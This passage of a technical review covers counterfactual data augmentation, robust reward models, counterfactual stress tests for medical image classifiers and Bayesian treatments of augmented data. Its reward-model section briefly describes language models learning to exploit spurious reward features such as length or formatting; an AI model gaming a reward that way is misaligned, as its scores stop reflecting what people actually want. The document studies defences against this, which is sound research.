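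Another response is to keep the data and change the training objective. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a classifier trained on the original data uses spurious features along with all the robust ones, while one trained with incomplete edits avoids the spurious features but misses some robust ones.

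A mixture of the two can be better than either. In the linear model with a = 0.25, the best mixture keeps full weight on the edited features and multiplies the original classifier's weights on the unedited robust features and the spurious features by 0.43. Its accuracy is 77.5% when the spurious features are unrelated to the label, compared with 76.0% without edits and 69.1% with them. But choosing 0.43 requires knowing how much of the unedited signal is spurious, which can't be determined from the data.

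Fan and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the ordinary loss instead of mixing classifiers directly. The first treats the original and edited examples as two environments E and adds

$$\sum_{E}\Bigl\lVert \nabla_{\omega}\,R_E(\omega\cdot f)\big|_{\omega=1}\Bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

where R_E is the loss in environment E and ω is a number that rescales the network's outputs f. The penalty is zero only if changing the scale slightly would not reduce the loss in either environment. This favours features whose relation to the label is the same in both.

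The second penalty splits the network's internal representation of each sentence into a part that affects the prediction and a part that does not. It penalises differences between an original sentence and its edit in the part that does not affect the prediction, because an edit should change only what relates to the label.

The table gives mean OOD accuracy in percent. The sentiment tests are reviews from three other sources, and the inference test is MNLI. "Automatic edits" refers to two datasets made by different programs.

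| Network and edited training data | Original examples alone | Edits added | Edits and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment, human edits | 85.4 | 88.4 | 90.1 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment, human edits | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.0 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment, automatic edits (A) | 90.3 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment, automatic edits (B) | 90.3 | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| BERT, inference, human edits | 54.3 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
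| RoBERTa, inference, human edits | 67.9 | 71.0 | 72.7 |

The penalties improved every result, by 1.2 to 5.9 points in these rows. The largest gains came where the automatic edits had lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 points. The penalties recovered only part of that loss, so leaving the edits out would have worked better.

Comparing edited data with the originals alone also favours the edited data, because the edits give the network more examples. When Fan and colleagues held the size of the training set fixed, they still found that edits usually helped the pretrained networks, on both inference and sentiment. This conflicts with the finding of Huang and colleagues, and different training methods may partly explain why.

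The errors support their explanation. Networks trained with edits had trouble with sentences whose structure determines the meaning, such as one that calls a film predictable but then praises its style and depth. The network trained on originals correctly classified this sentence as positive with a probability of 0.99, while the one trained with edits narrowly classified it as negative. Sentence structure is a robust feature, but the edits seldom cover it because workers tend to change only words. With the penalties, the network correctly classified the sentence as positive with a probability of 0.78.

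*PairCFR* (2024) also uses the link between an original and its edits. It applies contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing the representations of different examples, and uses the same revised film reviews and inference pairs.

### Reward models

More recent work applies counterfactual augmentation to reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, so it also learns to exploit any spurious feature that raises the score, such as length or formatting. Its answers may then differ greatly from those the reward model was trained on.

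The training data for a reward model are usually pairs of answers, A₁ and A₂, to a question Q, with a record of which one people preferred. If s is the model's score, the probability it gives to a preference for A₁ is

$$P(A_1\succ A_2\mid Q)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(Q,A_1)-s(Q,A_2))}} .$$

A difference in score of 2 means a probability of 0.88, and equal scores mean 0.5.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. These rewrites serve the same purpose as label-flipping edits, and covering several qualities separately should reduce the problem of incomplete edits.

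Crome also creates pairs that should be tied. It attaches two answers to an unrelated question, so that neither is relevant. Any remaining differences, such as length or style, should not affect the score, so the training target is a probability of 0.5. This method doesn't require anyone to name the spurious features. Before training, Crome discards rewritten pairs on which an ordinary reward model is already confident and correct.

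On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome's largest reported gains over the alternatives were 5.4% in average accuracy, 13.2% on safety questions and 7.2% on reasoning. A typical gain would be smaller. Srivastava and colleagues also had the reward model choose the best of N answers, a harder test because unusual spurious features are more likely to turn up as N grows. Crome's advantage persisted as N increased.

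The tied pairs are a less direct correction than a good label-preserving edit. A reward model could learn to give equal scores when neither answer fits the question, yet remain just as sensitive to length when both do. Changing the question also leaves some real qualities intact, such as whether an answer is false or dangerous. The measured gains suggest that the method works despite these problems, but they don't show how much the tied pairs contribute.

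Counterfactual augmentation can also overcorrect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines five biases in reward models, including preferences for jargon, vague answers and flattery. Its method adds the suspect feature to an answer that people had rejected and trains the model to rank that answer below the preferred one. The models then favoured all five features less, but their disagreement with human preferences rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structured formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

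The models had not initially favoured either feature more than people did, so the new examples taught them to undervalue both. Measuring the bias first would have avoided this. A feature that people like to some extent has a real effect on the label, so the model should learn the size of that effect, as in the method of Kumar and colleagues, rather than penalise the feature in every case.

A language model that rewrites answers freely can change more than intended. *DynaCF* (2026) instead uses fixed rules, such as simple word substitutions, and keeps an edit only if it stays close to the original. For mathematics and code, the edit must also preserve elements like numbers. Such rules make errors less likely but can only produce the kinds of edit that someone has written down.

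*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) changes how the reward model represents an answer, so it needs no edited examples. On mathematical questions, the model's average reward hardly varied with answer length (standard deviation 0.03), while ordinary reward models gave noticeably lower scores to longer answers. This is good evidence that the model has stopped using length as a shortcut, but it could still judge the content badly.

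### Counterfactuals as a test

An edited example too unreliable for training may still be useful for testing. Hospitals often want to know how a classifier will perform on another scanner, but they may lack enough labelled scans from it. Stress tests usually imitate a change of scanner by adjusting brightness or contrast, or adding blur, which may not resemble the real difference between scanners.

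Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, generate the missing scans instead. Like the generators that Ibrahim and colleagues compared, theirs edits an existing scan, changing the recorded scanner type and leaving the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. The test then compares accuracy on the original and generated images. They checked the test's predictions against real scans from the other scanner, matched for the proportions of each diagnosis.

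The main task was detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from two makes of scanner, Philips and IDC. Stammel and colleagues trained three architectures three times each on images from one scanner and tested them on images from the other, then did the reverse. They ran similar tests for changes in patients' recorded sex, for both changes together, and for new scanners in a mammography task. The table gives the correlation between predicted and real changes in performance, and the share of cases in which the counterfactual test correctly predicted the direction of change.

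| Change | Correlation: counterfactual test | Correlation: best simple test | Right direction: counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

The predicted size of the change was often close too. For classifiers tested on Philips X-rays, the counterfactual test had an average error of 0.017, compared with 0.041 to 0.045 for the simple tests. These errors are in average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that summarises how well a classifier ranks diseased patients above healthy ones. On IDC X-rays, though, adding blur was slightly more accurate than the counterfactual test, with an error of 0.031 against 0.032. In mammography, the counterfactual test underestimated the drop, especially for one of the three scanners.

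The correlation of 0.93 doesn't mean that the test can pick the most robust classifier. Performance fell for the nine classifiers moved to Philips images and rose for the nine moved to IDC images, so a test that predicted only this difference would have a high correlation. The counterfactual test had a Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, of 0.49. A test that separated the two groups perfectly but ranked classifiers at random within each would have an expected τ of 0.53.

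For recorded sex, τ was 0.70, which is too high to be explained by a difference between two groups alone, so the test also contained some information about which classifiers would do better. But the pneumonia results rest on few patients, as the scanner test had only 121 cases among its 6,179 real Philips images.

Stammel and colleagues also trained the generator on images from the target scanners, labelled with the scanner type but not the diagnosis. A hospital using the method therefore doesn't have to label new scans with diagnoses, but it still has to collect them. The method can't test a scanner that nobody has used, and a wrong assumption about what the scanner type affects would make the generated images misleading.

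### Testing a change in the mix of sources

Some shifts can be simulated without generating new examples. Suppose a hospital group combines clinical notes from two sites, one of which has mostly sent notes about drug misuse. If that site later sends ordinary notes, a classifier that has learned to associate the site with drug misuse will report too many cases. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a provenance shift and provides software that simulates it by resampling labelled data.

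The software controls the strength of the link between source and label through

$$\alpha=\frac{P(y=1\mid z=1)}{P(y=1\mid z=0)},$$

where z is the source. In the experiments, α was about 1/4 in training, so with equal numbers of each label and source, 20% of the examples from one source and 80% from the other were positive. The main OOD test reversed these proportions. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for some of the methods, on three text tasks with examples from different sources.

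| Method | Drug misuse | Hospital mortality | Hate speech | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| Repeating rare combinations | 87 | 47 | 58 | 64 |
| Discarding common combinations | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |
| LISA | 87 | 42 | 56 | 62 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 85 | 40 | 51 | 59 |
| MMD penalty | 85 | 38 | 51 | 58 |

Resampling did best on average, and discarding data worked at least as well as repeating it. LISA, a data augmentation method, came closest, but it also samples the groups evenly, which may account for much of its gain. Tan and colleagues did not test the kind of edited text that Feder and colleagues used. Their setting also suits resampling because one example in five breaks the link between source and label, which is not true of the hardest version of Waterbirds.

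Worst-group accuracy on ID data did not reliably predict OOD accuracy across five training runs, but α in the test data explained between 86% and 97% of the variation in OOD accuracy on the three tasks. Tan and colleagues suggest using this relation to estimate performance as the mix of incoming data changes.

The relation results partly from how the simulation works. Resampling changes how common each combination of source and label is, but not the examples within a combination. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the examples with a source's common label and 50% of those with its rare one. If the common label falls from 80% to 20% of that source's examples, accuracy falls from 82% to 58%, even though accuracy on each label is unchanged. The estimate is useful for this kind of shift, but it will miss changes in the notes themselves, such as a new template or a different group of patients.

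## Combining Bayesian methods with augmentation

Anyone who combines augmentation with Bayesian averaging has to decide how much to count each edited copy as evidence. Bayes' rule includes one likelihood term for each independent observation, and an edited copy is not independent of its original.

### Counting copies as evidence

Suppose ten patients have the same symptoms and seven of them have a disease. With a uniform prior on the disease probability θ, the posterior is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, and a 95% interval for θ runs from 0.39 to 0.89. Now suppose we add nine copies of each record, changing the hospital code but keeping the diagnosis. Treating all 100 records as independent observations gives a posterior proportional to θ⁷⁰(1 − θ)³⁰ and an interval from 0.60 to 0.78. This interval is about a third as wide, even though the data still come from only ten patients.

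Averaging the log-likelihood over the k versions of each example avoids this:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p\bigl(y_i\mid x_i^{(j)},w\bigr).$$

With ten versions of each record, the exponents 70 and 30 become 7 and 3 again, and the original posterior returns.

Averaging is exactly right here because the copies add no information about θ. A copy is more informative when the candidate models respond to it differently. In the cow example, a cow pasted onto sand multiplies the odds in favour of the shape rule by 19. Averaging over the original and the edit reduces that factor to the square root of 19, about 4.4. The table gives the resulting probability of "cow" for a new cow on sand.

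| Treatment of one edited picture | Most probable rule alone | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Original and edit averaged | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Edit counted as a full observation | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The benefits of the two methods are not additive. Bayesian averaging improves the prediction while the background rule is more probable than the shape rule, but makes it worse once the edit has made the shape rule more probable.

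Neither weighting is right in general. If someone pastes the same cow onto nine beaches, counting each picture fully multiplies the odds by 19⁹, about 320 billion, the same factor as for nine different cows. Averaging over all ten versions, including the original, multiplies the odds by only 14. The right factor is presumably in between, because the nine pictures share one animal and one label.

Nabarro, Ganev and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, give two reasons against counting every augmented copy as a separate observation. First, the labels would be independent only if a different person labelled each copy, but normally one person labels the original and the program reuses that label. Second, there is no correct number of copies, because a picture has infinitely many rotations, and counting them all would make the prior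 irrelevant. Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers check their sentence pairs, so by the first argument those pairs are closer to independent evidence than automatic copies are.

### What ordinary training does

Most programs don't store the copies. They draw a new random edit of each example whenever it comes up in training. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, worked out what this does to a sampler such as SGLD. The expected gradient is the gradient of the averaged log-likelihood, so with K possible edits t₁ to t_K the samples approach the distribution

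$$p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{K}p\bigl(y_i\mid t_j(x_i),w\bigr)^{1/K}.$$

Standard practice therefore averages over the copies automatically, and the same holds for variational inference.

However, the averaged log-likelihood does not come from a proper probability distribution over labels. Suppose a network choosing between "cow" and "camel" gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 for one version of a picture and 0.5 for another. Averaging the logarithms amounts to taking the geometric mean of each label's probabilities, which is 0.67 for "cow" and 0.22 for "camel". These add up to 0.89 instead of 1, and the total differs from picture to picture.

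Nabarro and colleagues instead average the network's outputs over the versions before taking the logarithm. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.70 for "cow" and averaging the logits gives 0.75, and in both cases the probabilities of the two classes add up to 1. The choice matters more when the outputs differ greatly between versions. If the logits for two classes are 10 and −10 for one version and −1 and 1 for the other, averaging logits gives the first class a probability above 0.999, while averaging probabilities gives it 0.56. Averaging probabilities thus penalises a network for responding to the edit, much as a pair penalty does.

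### The cold posterior effect

A cold posterior is one that somebody has artificially sharpened by raising it to a power greater than 1:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\bigl(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T},\qquad T<1 .$$

T is the temperature. At T = 1/2, odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and as T approaches zero all the weight moves to the MAP solution. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that sharpening the posterior improved the predictions of Bayesian networks. This cold posterior effect was surprising because the ordinary posterior (T = 1) should predict best if the model is right.

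Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues then used HMC and found that the cold posterior effect disappeared when they trained on the same examples without augmentation. One explanation for the effect is that augmentation produces an improper likelihood. Another is that the datasets are curated. If a dataset includes only pictures on which several annotators agreed, each label represents several votes and should carry more weight than a single vote. A third explanation is that the usual priors are wrong.

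Nabarro and colleagues tested the first explanation by sampling the weights of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with their proper likelihoods. In one set of experiments, they fixed eight versions of each picture in advance so they could compute the likelihood exactly. In the other, they kept drawing new crops and flips, which gives a close lower bound on the likelihood. The effect persisted except when they averaged logits over the fixed versions, the setting with the worst predictions. An improper likelihood therefore can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that a model with augmentation is closer to the truth, so the absence of the effect without augmentation may be the artefact.

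Kapoor and colleagues consider that interpretation highly questionable. They argue that a proper likelihood can still describe the data badly, since people don't label a photograph by considering all its possible crops. They attribute the effect to a wrong assumption about aleatoric uncertainty. With 100 classes and a uniform prior over class probabilities, one observed label raises the expected probability of its class to only 2/101, or about 2%. That is far too low for CIFAR images, whose labels are nearly all correct, and spreading the likelihood over many augmented copies lowers confidence further. Sharpening the likelihood to T = 0.01 raises the 2% to 50.5%.

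If this is right, building the assumption directly into the model should make sharpening unnecessary. Kapoor and colleagues did so with a "noisy Dirichlet" model, which adds a prior that favours confident predictions on the training inputs, whatever the class. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with the ordinary likelihood was most accurate at T = 0.001, but with the noisy Dirichlet model its accuracy was about the same at every temperature, including T = 1.

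The best temperature also depended on the type of augmentation. Judged by negative log-likelihood, it was 1 for simple flips, between 0.01 and 0.1 for random crops, and 0.0001 or lower for AugMix, which is much more varied. These results support a role for augmentation, but they don't justify setting T to 1/K, which would restore full counting. The best temperature also varied with the amount of label noise.

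Sharpening could help or harm under distribution shift. It weakens the disagreement that helps identify an unfamiliar input. At T = 1/2, the average would give "camel" a probability of 0.94 for the unedited cow example, up from 0.86. But sharpening also shrinks the unconstrained weights that make an exact posterior fragile on corrupted images, because raising a Gaussian prior to the power 1/T multiplies its variance by T. At T = 0.01, the 100 brightened pixels of the MNIST example would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. This benefit requires sharpening the prior as well as the likelihood. The CIFAR-10 experiments on temperature used ordinary test pictures, so they don't show which effect is larger.

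### Comparing classifiers across environments

Some methods use Bayesian inference to enforce invariance rather than to average predictions. Invariant risk minimisation, introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues, trains on data from several environments, such as the two countries with different shares of cows on grass. It looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. Lin, Dong and colleagues, in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), point out that a large network that memorises its training data meets this condition trivially, because its loss is zero in every environment even if its classifier uses the background.

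Their method, BIRM, replaces the single classifier with a posterior over classifiers. Let u be the weights of the layers that compute the features and w those of the classifier on top. BIRM fits one Gaussian posterior q to the pooled data and another, qᵉ, to each environment e, then chooses u to maximise

$$\sum_e\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D^e\mid w,u)]+\lambda\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D^e\mid w,u)]-\mathbb{E}_{q^e}[\log p(D^e\mid w,u)]\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

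The first term rewards features that predict the labels. The second compares the pooled posterior with the local one. If the features include the background, the local posterior fits its own country's data better than the pooled posterior does, and the second term penalizes the difference.

The main test used digits whose colour matched the label in 90% of pictures in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test set. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so even a model that identified every digit correctly by shape would score about 75%. The table gives test accuracy in percent. IRMv1 and REx are two non-Bayesian versions of the method.

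| Method | 50,000 training pictures | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.8 | 13.6 | 18.2 | 21.0 |
| IRMv1 | 67.5 | 58.7 | 35.6 | 26.2 |
| REx | 69.1 | 63.4 | 43.2 | 32.6 |
| BIRM | 70.0 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary training, no colour cue | 72.5 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

BIRM barely beats REx when data are plentiful but is far ahead when data are scarce, as one would expect if BIRM prevents memorisation. Simpler safeguards did not match BIRM; with 10,000 images, the best combination of weight decay and early stopping raised IRMv1 to 50.7%. On two harder image tasks, BIRM beat the best alternative by 4.6 and 7.0 points.

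BIRM takes only 1.1 to 1.5 times as long to train as IRMv1. It uses no sampled classifiers at test time, so it gives the user a single prediction and can't use disagreement among classifiers sampled from the posterior to estimate uncertainty.

Xiao, Shen and colleagues (2021) had earlier combined the two ideas differently in *A Bit More Bayesian*. They treat the last two layers as uncertain and penalise the KL divergence between the distributions these layers produce for examples of the same class from different environments. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, this method reached 43.8% with 5,000 coloured digits. Lin and colleagues attribute this result to mislabelled examples, which lead the method to match pictures of different classes. Such labels are common in tests of invariant risk minimisation, so the comparison may not carry over to cleaner data.

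### Averaging over contexts as well as weights

Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2024), in *Robust Domain Generalisation with Causal Invariant Bayesian Neural Networks*, start from a causal question: what would the label be if someone set the image independently of the circumstances that usually come with it? Their answer involves averaging over other images as well as over weights. The network adds the representation of the input to that of each of 16 other pictures, called the context, and passes the sums through a small classifier with randomly sampled weights. It then averages the outputs. Training minimises

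$$\mathrm{CE}(\hat y,\bar y)+\beta\sum_{i<j}\bigl\lVert f_{w_i}(x)-f_{w_j}(x)\bigr\rVert^2+\text{KL terms}.$$

CE is the cross-entropy between the prediction ŷ and a mixed label ȳ, which is 40% the correct label and 60% the labels of the context pictures. The KL terms keep the representations and weights close to standard Gaussians. The middle term penalises differences between the predictions of sampled classifiers, in order to treat different weights alike if they compute the same function. But it also discourages the disagreement one would want to measure on unfamiliar inputs.

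On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 73.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18 to 76.3%. On randomly displaced images, it rose from 59.9% to 64.6% at the mildest level and from 28.4% to 30.1% at the most severe. The baseline is weak, since this architecture can reach about 95% on standard CIFAR-10 images. The number of sampled weights hardly affected accuracy, but using four context images instead of one clearly improved it. The gain therefore seems to come more from mixing in other images than from Bayesian averaging, although sampling more weights did shorten training.

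### Edited pictures with uncertain labels

Augmentation can also target confidence directly. Singla, Murali and colleagues, in *Augmentation by Counterfactual Explanation* (2023), take a trained classifier f and build a generator G that alters a picture x until the classifier's output matches a requested set of probabilities c. The generator and a second network, the discriminator D, train on the objective

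$$\min_G\max_D\;\lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}\,(L_{\mathrm{adv}}+L_{\mathrm{reg}})+\lambda_f\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(G(x,c))\,\|\,c\bigr)+\lambda_{\mathrm{rec}}L_{\mathrm{rec}} .$$

The adversarial term makes the generated pictures realistic, L_reg makes them change smoothly, the KL term enforces the requested output, and L_rec preserves the rest of the picture. The generator can turn a cat into a dog in small steps, and each step becomes a training example labeled c, for instance 60% cat and 40% dog. Singla and colleagues then fine-tune the classifier on 70% real and 30% generated pictures, so that it learns to make less confident predictions for pictures that fall between classes. The discriminator separately rejects pictures unlike any in the training data.

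The table shows accuracy in percent and the AUROC for detecting classes absent from training. The edits were applied to a single network, which was compared with two Bayesian methods, dropout and a five-network ensemble.

| Task | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after edits | AUROC: before | AUROC: after edits | AUROC: dropout | AUROC: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 99.4 | 99.5 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
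| Digits | 95.7 | 95.4 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Faces | 89.4 | 86.8 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Skin lesions | 85.9 | 81.2 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The edits improved detection on all four tasks, but the ensemble did better on every one and needed no generator. The edits also lowered accuracy on skin lesions by almost five points. The method did best on pictures from entirely different datasets. For example, its AUROC for telling faces from skin lesions was 0.97, compared with 0.91 for the ensemble, but the 0.97 comes from the discriminator, not the fine-tuned classifier.

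The labels come from the classifier that the method is meant to correct, so the edits can't remove a shortcut the classifier has already learned. If it recognises cows by grass, the fine-tuning data could contain cows on sand labelled as camels, which would strengthen its reliance on the background.

### Which part does the work?

Testing whether a combination beats its parts would require comparing four models on the same shift: an ordinary network, one with Bayesian averaging, one with edits or an invariance penalty, and one with both. Lin and colleagues compared BIRM with invariance penalties alone but not with Bayesian averaging alone. The main comparison by Gendron and colleagues also lacks a purely Bayesian network. Singla and colleagues tested edits, dropout and ensembles side by side but never trained an ensemble on the edited pictures. Xiao and colleagues did test the components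 of their method separately, and they report that invariant learning benefited from the Bayesian treatment.

### Choosing which examples to edit

Singla and colleagues chose which pictures to edit at random. If edits are expensive, a user could instead start with the pictures that sampled networks disagree on most. In the cow example, the two rules agree on every original training picture, so measuring disagreement on the originals doesn't help choose which to edit. For a cow pasted onto sand, the disagreement is 0.21 nats. The user therefore has to generate candidate edits first, then measure disagreement on them before paying anyone to check the labels. Total entropy would be a worse guide, because it is also high for a botched edit that shows no recognisable animal.

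This ranking works worst when the posterior strongly favors a spurious rule, which is also when edits are most needed. If the background rule had 99% of the posterior weight instead of 90%, disagreement about the same cow on sand would fall to 0.03 nats. For the skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks, disagreement could be close to zero, and erasing the marks would rank near the bottom. Spending part of the budget on randomly chosen edits, or on features that a specialist already suspects, would reduce this risk.
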